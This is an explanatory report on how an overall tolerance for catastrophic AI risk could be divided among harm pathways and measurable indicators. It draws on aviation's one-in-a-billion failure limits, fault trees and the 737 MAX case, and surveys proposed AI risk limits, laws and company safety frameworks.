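# Dividing an overall tolerance for catastrophic AI risk among pathways and intermediate states

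## What does it mean to divide a risk tolerance?

Dividing a risk tolerance is a way of setting safety limits. A society, or a regulator acting for it, first decides how much harm it will accept from a technology. It then divides that amount among the ways the harm could occur, and holds each part of the system to its share. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power have used numerical limits on risk for decades. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed a similar way of deriving limits for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) from an accepted level of harm.

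*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, so a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people comes to 0.01 expected deaths a year. Expected harm alone doesn't show how severe an accident would be. One death every year and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a thousand deaths have the same expected harm, yet many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many. A usable limit therefore has to specify the harm as well as its probability.

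### The terms, in a block of flats

Suppose a housing association that owns a large block of flats decides that the chance of a fire there killing anyone should be no higher than 1 in 1,000 per year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) That limit is its overall tolerance, meaning the highest probability of a stated level of harm, per unit of time, that it will accept from all causes together. The unit of time matters because 1 in 1,000 per day would be a far looser limit.

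A fire might start because a pan catches light, a cable overheats, or someone falls asleep with a cigarette. A pathway is a sequence of events that leads from a source to the harm, and its budget is the share of the overall tolerance that the association assigns to it. The association might assign 4 in 10,000 to cooking, 3 in 10,000 to wiring and 2 in 10,000 to smoking, and hold back the remaining 1 in 10,000 as a reserve for kinds of fire nobody has listed.

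Deaths are too rare for the association to check the wiring budget by counting them, so it uses an intermediate state, a condition that precedes the harm and can lead to it. Here, that state is a wiring fire that spreads beyond the room where it began. If one such fire in 50 kills somebody, the conditional probability of harm is 2%, so a budget of 3 in 10,000 allows a yearly chance of 0.0003 / 0.02 = 1.5% that a wiring fire spreads that far.

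One spreading fire in 67 years is still too rare to measure in a single building, but an electrician can count the circuits that carry more current than their rating. That count is a risk indicator, a measurable proxy for how dangerous the wiring is. The electrician can also test what share of the circuit breakers cut the current in time. That share is a safeguard indicator, a proxy for how well the protections work. The association's final rule might require at least 99 breakers in 100 to pass the test if more than 5 circuits in 100 are overloaded, without mentioning the 1 in 1,000 tolerance it came from.

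### Four steps from a total to a measurement

Written out in general, the chain is short:

1. Set the overall tolerance, *T*.
2. Split it among the pathways and a reserve, so that *T* = *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ + *r*, where each *b* is a pathway budget and *r* is the reserve.
3. For each pathway, turn the budget into a limit on an intermediate state. If the harm follows that state with probability *c*, the state may occur with a probability of at most *b* / *c*.
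4. Turn that limit into thresholds on things people can measure: a value of the risk indicator, and the value that the safeguard indicator must reach once the risk indicator gets there.

The budgets in step 2 can be added even when the pathways depend on one another, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. If every listed pathway stays within its budget, the listed pathways together stay within the total. Step 3 holds only if the pathway has to pass through the chosen state and *c* is roughly right. Step 4 needs a full risk model, which describes how each event leads to the next and how likely each link is.

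In AI, a pathway might be people releasing a pathogen that a model helped them engineer. An intermediate state might be the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system. The usual risk indicator is a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Much of the vocabulary comes from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which calls risk indicators "key risk indicators" (KRIs) and safeguard indicators "key control indicators" (KCIs). Under a deliberately fictional rule in the paper, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the developer must hold its security at a specified level to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%. If the developer cannot reach the required safeguard, it must stop development until it can.

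Campos and colleagues also describe a tolerance as a budget that a developer may allocate among capabilities. Koessler and colleagues cover a different part of the chain, using a risk model to get from a limit on harm to a threshold on what an AI model can do. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continually estimating an AI system's risk, writes one total as a sum of budgets for datasets, hardware and models. But these are components of a system, and one component can contribute to many kinds of harm. None of the three proposals traces a single total through every pathway to a measurement.

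### Starting from the capability instead

The four steps run top-down, from harm to measurement, but AI developers have mostly worked bottom-up, naming a dangerous ability and attaching safeguards to it. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), such thresholds are the most common criteria for acceptable risk in frontier AI, with capability standing in for likelihood and severity. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI meant that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding obliges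 OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards, but the threshold doesn't include a probability of disaster with or without them.

The newest proposals take the same approach. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have suggested common limits on capability that a company could exceed only after showing adequate safeguards. It says they favour basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is only distantly related to the number of deaths a model might cause.

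There are still good reasons to work bottom-up. A laboratory can test what a model does now, whereas Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of the harm that will follow still highly unreliable. They recommend that companies use limits on risk to help choose capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They criticise the habit of asking whether a capability could cause a catastrophe without asking how likely that is. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too lax, but it can just as easily make it too strict, since the people who would misuse a model may have no access to it, or society may have improved its defences.

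### The tolerance nobody has written down

A developer that works bottom-up still accepts some level of risk. SaferAI, where most of Campos's team worked, illustrates this in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* with an imagined dispute of a kind its staff say they often encountered. The dispute is about ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that corresponds to a certain degree of dangerous capability and has its own set of protections. One speaker thinks ASL-3 is too dangerous and describes a scenario, which they consider quite likely, that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5% with those protections in place, and considers this acceptable because it would be hard to get much lower and inaction is at least as risky.

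The two speakers began by arguing about a safety level. By the end, they have disagreed about the odds of a catastrophe and started to discuss how much risk is worth taking, which no evaluation of the model can determine. A 5% chance of a million deaths is an expected harm of 50,000 deaths. The second speaker had already accepted roughly that much expected harm by judging the protections sufficient, before the question made it explicit. The figure is also incomplete, because the speakers never mention a time period. A tolerance of 5% per year is much higher than one of 5% over twenty years, which is about 0.26% per year.

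Campos and colleagues give the general reason, which is that the risk model links the risk indicator's threshold, the safeguard indicator's threshold and the tolerance, so that fixing any two determines the third. A developer that chooses a capability level and a set of safeguards therefore also chooses a level of risk, just as the housing association would have done if it had posted its rule about circuits and breakers without ever thinking of 1 in 1,000. A company's policy determines how much risk people actually run, but estimating that risk takes a risk model, and the two speakers, who have different models in mind, would get different numbers from the same policy.

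An unstated tolerance is hard to challenge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates one framework that states no explicit tolerance. The nearest substitute is a threshold for AI that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The raters advised the company to state the maximum risk it will accept in each domain, preferably as a probability and a severity, and to keep that separate from its indicators.

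### What the division is for

One use of dividing a risk tolerance is to compare thresholds for different risks. A threshold for help with biological weapons and a threshold for autonomous hacking have no common scale, so a company can set one at a much higher level of risk than the other without noticing. Limits in the same unit, such as expected deaths per year, would show the mismatch and let the company put its safety effort where it does the most good. Thresholds are also hard to compare between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind states its cyber threshold in terms of added expected harm and OpenAI in terms of what a model can do, so the same model might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

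Their remedy is to translate everything into expected harm. For each pathway, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm of a success, subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, and add up the results. They present the resulting figures for cyberattacks as illustrations that rest largely on their own assumptions. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too thin to support any number. Two dangers can be compared in a common unit only if someone can estimate both. The comparison comes from the estimates, as Koessler and colleagues point out, and a company could make those without setting any limit. Setting a limit adds a commitment, made before anyone has a product waiting for release and a motive to find the estimate acceptable.

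The other use is to add up the risks that separate limits allow. Koessler and colleagues describe how the US aerospace industry once had three separate limits for rocket launches, each of 30 in a million: one for explosive debris, one for toxic release and one for blast pressure. The industry later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three hazards combined, which is close to the old sum of 90 in a million. Each old limit showed only a third of the total risk allowed. Similarly, three AI thresholds that each allow a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe can together allow up to 3%, and without an overall tolerance there is nothing to compare that 3% with. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the absolute level of risk can also rise undetected because many developers measure only the risk that a new model adds to a baseline, often the models already on the market, and that baseline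 keeps moving.

### Shares, gaps and bad models

The arithmetic doesn't determine the shares. The housing association could have split its 9 in 10,000 equally, or by how cheaply it can make each kind of fire rarer, or by how much the tenants value cooking over smoking. Campos and colleagues would have experts guide the allocation based on the benefits of each capability, strategic priorities and the model's intended focus, so a developer concentrating on coding might assign more of its budget to cyber misuse. The company's product plans would then help determine which dangers the public bears. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, experts brought together by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD at the AI Action Summit stressed that thresholds are full of value judgements and that expressing them as probabilities can hide this.

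The list of pathways may also be incomplete. If tenants start charging electric bicycles in the hallway, the association has no budget for battery fires, only a reserve whose size it more or less guessed. Koessler and colleagues say comprehensive risk models are extremely difficult to develop, particularly for a general-purpose technology, and suggest starting with a small number of key scenarios. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats the advice. This is a sensible way to start, but a developer that divides its whole tolerance among the few scenarios it has modelled leaves none for the scenarios it hasn't.

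The structure of the risk model can also be wrong. If the association assumed that one spreading fire in 50 kills somebody, and the true figure is one in 30, it can correct the number. But if the cladding on the outside of the building burns, so that fire climbs the façade instead of moving from room to room, better figures for the old model will not help. Doubt about the model's structure is called model uncertainty. Campos and colleagues concede that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how AI harms would materialise, and that present methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a given safeguard keeps risk below a tolerance. At the AI Action Summit, some experts doubted for similar reasons that AI could copy the precise limits used in aviation and nuclear power, since AI systems are novel, keep changing, are general-purpose and have a short record of accidents. Others replied that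 nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were first discussed. SaferAI adds that the early nuclear estimates were poor, but that making them forced experts to publish their methods, and outside criticism improved them. This history supports starting to estimate more strongly than it supports relying on the first results, especially when the estimate comes from the company that wants to release the AI model. Koessler and colleagues expect such companies to be tempted to give low figures. One of their remedies is to break a scenario such as a biological attack into stages and give each stage to a different assessor.

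## How does aviation arrive at one in a billion per failure condition?

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to convince a regulator that the aircraft's systems are safe enough. The manufacturer and regulator assess the systems one failure condition at a time. A failure condition is a defined effect on the aircraft and its occupants, caused by one or more failures. For example, a cracked hydraulic pump is a failure that might contribute to the loss of all pitch control, which is a failure condition.

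US rules require every catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide for manufacturers, translates that phrase into a probability of about one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹, per flight hour.

### From one in a million to one in a billion

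The figure goes back to Concorde. According to the historical appendix in the FAA's guide, the British aviation authority used accident records in the 1960s to put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that roughly 10% of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, and concluded that a new aircraft's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

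The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the European body that preceded today's EU regulator, gave the same derivation in its guide *System Design and Analysis*. It justified the 10⁻⁷ total by arguing that new designs should be no worse than existing ones. In this account, the total therefore came from the harm that aviation was already causing, not from asking the public how much harm it would accept.

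A total of 10⁻⁷ for all systems together is awkward to enforce. As the JAA pointed out, nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets it until someone has analysed every system on board and combined the results. The British authority found this onerous and somewhat impractical, so it took a shortcut. It assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total:

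10⁻⁶ (severe accidents per flight hour) × 1/10 (due to systems) ÷ 100 (failure conditions) = 10⁻⁹

The JAA admitted that it had "arbitrarily" assumed "about 100" conditions. The version of the derivation taught by the training company Sassofia (2024) also uses the word "arbitrarily". The FAA's history gives the same figures as the JAA, but its wording is "no more than one hundred". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the edition that the 2024 guide replaced, gives the one in a billion without the derivation and attributes such criteria to historical data on accidents and incidents.

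### A share, not a total

One in a billion per flight hour is the limit for a single failure condition, and the accident rate that aviation accepts is higher because it is the sum over many conditions. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. Over that time, one failure condition exactly at its limit would occur 0.09 times on average. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody expects the condition to occur during the entire life of all aircraft of the type. But if the aircraft had a hundred such conditions, all exactly at their limits, the fleet would suffer nine catastrophes on average.

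Anyone in the AI debate who quotes one in a billion as aviation's total overstates the derivation's strictness about aircraft systems by a factor of a hundred. Compared with the accident rate from all causes, where the derivation started, the error is a factor of a thousand. In the previous section's terms for AI, 10⁻⁷ corresponds to the overall tolerance and 10⁻⁹ to a single pathway's budget. A developer that adopted 10⁻⁹ as its overall tolerance and then split it among pathways would be dividing a number that the British authority had already reached by dividing 10⁻⁷ by a hundred. Even the 10⁻⁷ covers only accidents caused by aircraft systems, and the FAA states that none of its values are goals or expectations for the accident rate.

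Less severe failure conditions get looser limits. The FAA uses five classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
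| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

### Passing the budget down to a pump

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so no test programme could confirm the limit directly. Engineers instead calculate the probability, often with a fault tree, a diagram that works down from the failure condition to the component failures that could produce it. Two kinds of gate connect the levels. At an OR gate, any one input is enough to cause the event above, and for rare events the probabilities roughly add. At an AND gate, all the inputs have to occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

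Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft loses pitch control if either its hydraulic power or its electronic controllers fail. This is an OR gate, so engineers could give each route half of the one in a billion, which is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. Hydraulic power comes from a main pump and a standby, and is lost only if both fail, which makes it an AND gate. If the standby has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being already dead when the crew needs it, the main pump may fail at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, because 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 1/1,000 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is one failure in two million hours, a rate engineers can measure across a large fleet.

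The standby pump's figure determines how often mechanics must test it. Suppose the pump fails once in 100,000 hours on average and nobody notices when it does. If mechanics test it every 100 hours, the chance that it has failed at any moment is at most 100/100,000, or 1 in 1,000. If they test it every 1,000 hours, that chance can reach 1 in 100, and the hydraulic route can exceed its budget tenfold. The calculation thus translates a limit too low to verify by observation into a failure rate for the supplier and an inspection interval for the airline.

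A design can meet the limit of one in a billion per flight hour and still not comply. The FAA gives a worked example with seven combinations of failures, each of which would cause the same catastrophic condition. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ for a 2.5-hour flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is just within the limit. The FAA still marks three of the seven as non-compliant. In one, the probability that a component has failed unnoticed is 4 in 1,000, but US rules allow at most 1 in 1,000. In the other two, a hidden fault leaves the aircraft one failure away from catastrophe, and that failure is too likely. The FAA also warns that a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

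### No single failure may be catastrophic

Regulators used rules of this kind before they used probabilities. In the early years of aviation, they judged a system partly by what would happen if one part of it failed. Engineers must still assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and must ensure that the failure wouldn't be catastrophic. Regulators therefore reject a valve whose failure would destroy the aircraft, even if its calculated failure rate is one in a trillion, but they may accept two far less reliable valves if either can do the job alone.

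There is a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree won't happen. The FAA doesn't let manufacturers justify this exception with probabilities, or with a clean record alone. It wrote in 1988 that even extensive experience of a failure not occurring "can never be enough".

The rule also covers a weakness in the fault tree. Multiplying the probabilities at an AND gate can give a figure that is far too low if the inputs are linked. Adding them at an OR gate, as with the pathway budgets in the previous section, never gives too low a figure, even if the inputs are linked. In the invented example, suppose that contaminated fluid disables both pumps together once in ten million flight hours. The hydraulic route then has 200 times the probability that its budget allows, although the figures for the separate pumps are correct.

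The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two pumps that share contaminated fluid count as one component, and the design has to change. To find such links, engineers study what else is installed in the same part of the aircraft and what a bird strike, a burst tyre or lightning could damage at the same time. They also look for design or maintenance mistakes that would affect both the main system and its backup.

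For AI, this may be the more useful half of the aviation method. An AI developer might rely on a model's refusals, a filter on its outputs and monitoring of its users, and multiply their probabilities of failure. But if one way of disguising a request gets past both the refusals and the filter, the two would count as one safeguard under aviation's rule.

### Software gets a level instead of a probability

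Airlines can record how often pumps wear out, but software fails because of mistakes that were in it from the start, which may stay hidden until an unusual combination of inputs exposes them. In its 1988 guide, the FAA considered it infeasible to assess the number or kinds of errors left in a program after testing, and said that its methods for showing compliance did not in general apply directly to software. In the 2024 edition, it adds that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states that such a system could be in.

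Software is assigned a development assurance level. Development assurance is the planned, systematic work of finding and correcting errors in a system's requirements, design and implementation, and it must be more rigorous when a malfunction would be more severe. DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, has five levels. Level A applies to software whose errors could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, Level B to hazardous conditions, Level C to major ones, Level D to minor ones, and Level E to software with no effect on safety. At Level C, the tests must exercise every statement in the program. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome, and more of the checking must be independent of the developers.

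Reaching Level A doesn't demonstrate that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, and the standard has no formula for converting a level into a failure rate. The severity of a failure still determines how much effort the software needs, but the numerical budget applies only to the hardware.

A proposal that applies aviation's one-in-a-billion figure to an AI model is applying it to software, which aviation regulators decline to do. Development assurance, the alternative, would also be hard to transfer. It depends on stating what a system must do and checking that its parts do it, but developers train a large model on data rather than writing its individual parts to a specification.

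Like software errors, pilots' mistakes aren't assigned a probability, because both editions of the FAA's guide treat this as infeasible. If a crew can recognise the failure and the required response doesn't overload them, the analysis may assume that they will respond correctly. This is a large assumption, given that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) noted in its 2007 guidance on equipment for flight crews, *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, that analysts had identified crew performance and error as significant factors in most accidents involving large airliners.

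The FAA also exempts certain emergency-exit equipment from the probability limits, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the odds. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Its definition of the external events that an analysis should consider also excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. That omission is serious for AI, because a pathway such as the release of an engineered pathogen begins with someone who intends harm and will look for a way around the weakest safeguard. Component failure rates can't be used to estimate how often such a person will succeed.

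### How good are the assumptions?

The assumed count of one hundred catastrophic failure conditions is the least supported number in the derivation. If an aircraft has 300 such conditions, all at their limits, the total is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, three times the intended figure. The FAA says it began assigning probabilities in 1982 mainly to keep the growing number of safety-critical systems from raising the probability of a catastrophe. A fixed limit per condition can't guarantee this, because each new condition adds its own allowance to the total. The limit is a shortcut meant to avoid adding up the conditions, so a manufacturer that follows it may never discover that the assumed count was wrong. The count also depends on how engineers separate one condition from another.

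According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the limit of one in a billion to some electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas. But the federation describes the figure of one hundred catastrophic failure conditions as an assumption about a typical large aircraft. A small electric aircraft might have far fewer, or more, and the same limit per condition would then give a different total risk.

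Equal shares are less of a problem. They probably waste money, because some conditions are much cheaper to prevent than others, but the sum stays the same however the regulator divides it.

The numbers that go into a fault tree are rougher than a limit of one in a billion suggests. The FAA accepts that data on component failures are not usually precise enough for accurate estimates, so a calculated result up to three times the catastrophic limit can still pass. Estimates of the same event can also differ widely. For a flight condition that requires a stall warning, the FAA's list of accepted probabilities gives 1 in 100 per flight based on observations in service, and 4 in a million based on a later study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The older value is 2,500 times higher and, in this case, more cautious. Where manufacturers cannot validate critical data, the FAA wants them to build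 extra caution into the analysis or the design.

All of these numbers depend on how failure conditions are identified and classified, a process the FAA describes as "necessarily qualitative". Yet moving a condition from catastrophic to hazardous makes its probability limit a hundred times looser and removes the ban on single failures causing it.

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known case of misclassification. Its flight-control function MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two airliners. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

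According to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had classed unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the nose and not the sensor fault that would cause it. The test pilots therefore never had to deal with the other warnings that the same fault set off on the two flights that crashed.

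A major failure condition may occur ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one, and a single failure is allowed to cause it. Once Boeing had chosen the major class, the rules for catastrophic conditions no longer prevented a design that depended on one sensor. The error was in a judgement about people, whose mistakes the method does not quantify. A more precise failure rate for the sensor would not have exposed it, and neither would a search for bugs, since MCAS did what its designers had specified.

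Regulators already had reason to doubt such judgements. In its 2007 guidance, EASA acknowledged that designs known to contribute to crew error had sometimes been approved because training or procedures would supposedly make up for them, and it warned against that reasoning. After the MAX crashes, the US Congress reformed certification in a 2020 law. The FAA's 2024 guide carries out one of that law's instructions by emphasising clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times to them. Manufacturers should now check that crews will recognise a warning, and consider what happens if they respond late or not at all.

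### The defence from experience

The FAA has kept the values from the Concorde programme because, in its view, experience in service has shown that they lead to acceptable safety when manufacturers combine them with fail-safe design and engineering judgement. Flying has become safer. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died per 13.7 million boardings worldwide in 2018–2022, compared with one per 350,000 in 1968–1977. The later period includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

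This is good evidence for aviation safety as a whole but much weaker evidence for the one-in-a-billion limit. Pilot training, air traffic control and terrain warnings all improved over the same decades, and aircraft systems accounted for only a tenth of severe accidents in the original estimate. The single-failure rule may have prevented more accidents than the numerical limit, but since manufacturers have to meet both, the accident record can't show how much each contributed.

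The British authority could start from one severe accident per million flight hours because airliners had already flown, and crashed, often enough for it to estimate a rate. AI's record is too short for that, so developers would need another basis for setting the overall risk tolerance that they divide among pathways.

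## Is there an overall tolerance for AI risk to divide?

There is no agreed overall tolerance for AI risk. No regulator has set one, and the few proposed numbers come from individual researchers. Laws and company policies describe how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but they don't set a limit on how likely it is allowed to be.

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators in other industries have set numerical limits on risk in three ways. Some looked at the risks people already accept in common activities such as driving, and a few systematically weighed costs against benefits. Most seem to have reviewed the limits used in other industries or countries and copied them. The number in the main proposal for AI also comes from elsewhere.

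### One in 100 million per year

That proposal comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes testimony he gave in December 2025, before the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. Asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AI, he replied that the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and the like. He thought humanity would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year.

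He reached a similar figure by comparison with nuclear power in an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). Taking one in ten million per year as the tolerable risk of a reactor meltdown, he argued that the limit for human extinction should lie somewhere from one in 100 million to one in a billion.

The nuclear premise is stricter than most real nuclear limits. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), a forum post that collects numerical limits from many fields, lists limits on the yearly chance of reactor core damage of 1 in 10,000 for the United States and Japan, and 1 in 100,000 for France, Russia, Finland and Canada. It gives 1 in 10 million only as the French and Russian limit on a large release of radioactive material. If Russell had started from 1 in 100,000 and tightened it by the same factor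 of ten to a hundred, his limit would have been between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million.

That factor is also a matter of judgement. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, and no meltdown could kill more than a tiny fraction of that. Even a 1 in 100 million yearly risk of extinction amounts to 80 expected deaths a year, counting only people alive today.

The comparison with asteroids does not depend on the nuclear figure, and its order of magnitude is plausible, since the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs happened 66 million years ago. But humanity never chose to accept the risk from asteroids, so that risk is weak evidence of what people would tolerate from a technology. Regulators can also set limits far below a background risk. Zamalloa-Chion notes that the US nuclear safety goals hold a plant's contribution to the risk of death below 0.1% of the background. The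 same rule applied to Russell's figure would give a limit of 1 in 100 billion per year.

Other precedents are even further apart. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in the UK, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Russell's limit for the death of everyone falls within this range. The Dutch nuclear industry uses a formula that becomes stricter as accidents grow, allowing a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/N² for an accident with 10 × N deaths. For 100 deaths, N is 10 and the limit is 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. For eight billion deaths, N is 800 million and the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁻²³. Nobody wrote the formula with extinction in mind, and no risk estimate could show that an AI company met it. Copying from other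 industries therefore doesn't settle the number, because their limits vary too much.

### Numbers that are not totals

Campos and colleagues give the example of a 10% per year cap on the chance that a large language model (the kind of system behind today's chatbots) helps someone damage critical infrastructure. They use it to show how a company could combine a verbal scenario with a numerical probability while full quantification is still too difficult. The cap covers a single scenario, so it would be one pathway's budget in a scheme that divides a total, though readers could easily mistake it for an overall tolerance. It would also be a generous budget, because at 10% per year an attack of this kind becomes more likely than not within seven years.

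Zamalloa-Chion doesn't propose a number for AI either, but argues that the tolerance should be considerably lower than for the collapse of a skyscraper, because everyone's life is at stake and there would be no second chance. For comparison, the post gives the limit in US building standards for the sudden, spreading collapse of a hospital, which is one in ten million per year. Zamalloa-Chion mainly recommends making the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and considers this more important than a perfectly calibrated estimate.

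Governments and companies have also discussed thresholds without setting an overall tolerance. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define that point by a model's capabilities, its safeguards or the context of its use, as well as by estimates of risk. Recommendations written to help them have addressed one category of risk at a time, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and socioeconomic disruption.

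### Laws that define the harm

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act uses the same levels of harm. Neither law sets a maximum probability. "Foreseeable and material" rules out far-fetched scenarios, but a company could apply those words to a 1-in-10 chance or a 1-in-10,000 chance. Aviation standards define a catastrophic failure condition and also limit its probability to about one in a billion per flight hour.

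SB 53 instead relies on companies' own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If the framework doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe, the company can't violate it by exceeding one.

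Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code requires each company to sort each systemic risk into tiers, mainly according to what a model can do, and to write its own criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues report that a company may express its risk estimates as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or just as a word such as "moderate".

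The Code also calls for a safety margin to allow for improvements in a model after its assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and people who get around the safeguards. This is sensible, but a margin has to be measured from a limit. A company that sets its limit at 1% per year and keeps its estimate below 0.1% has a tenfold margin, whereas a company that calls its risk "moderate" cannot calculate one. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often leave out the margin altogether.

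### What company frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of all 12 companies that had published one after the Seoul summit, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They gave each framework a score from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they derived from the proposal by Campos and colleagues. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, a second scored the remaining group, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The scores were based only on the frameworks, so companies got no credit for what they had written elsewhere or for unannounced practices.

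Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none described a process for choosing a tolerance.

Many companies did describe the severity of the harm they want to prevent, but they set different thresholds. xAI's policy on misuse refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Google DeepMind associates its thresholds with a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define "heightened risk" or "severe harm". It also excludes misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals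 its developers didn't intend, from its acceptance criteria because it regards its thresholds for that danger as exploratory. A promise to keep the yearly chance of "severe harm" below 1% would therefore mean something different at each of these companies.

The scores deserve some caution because most of the assessors work at SaferAI, as did most of the team behind the criteria, so the percentages measure how far each framework is from SaferAI's own ideal. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The assessors acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. The central finding doesn't depend on the scoring, though, because anyone can check whether a framework states a maximum probability.

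The assessors also compared the companies with an imaginary one that combined the best score on every criterion. It would get 75% for governance, which covers matters such as audits and board oversight, but only 28% for analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow good governance from banking or nuclear power, whereas methods for setting and applying an AI risk tolerance may not exist yet. This is a fair defence of a company that can't estimate its risk, but a weaker defence of one that won't say how much risk it would accept, which is a decision about values that doesn't require an estimate.

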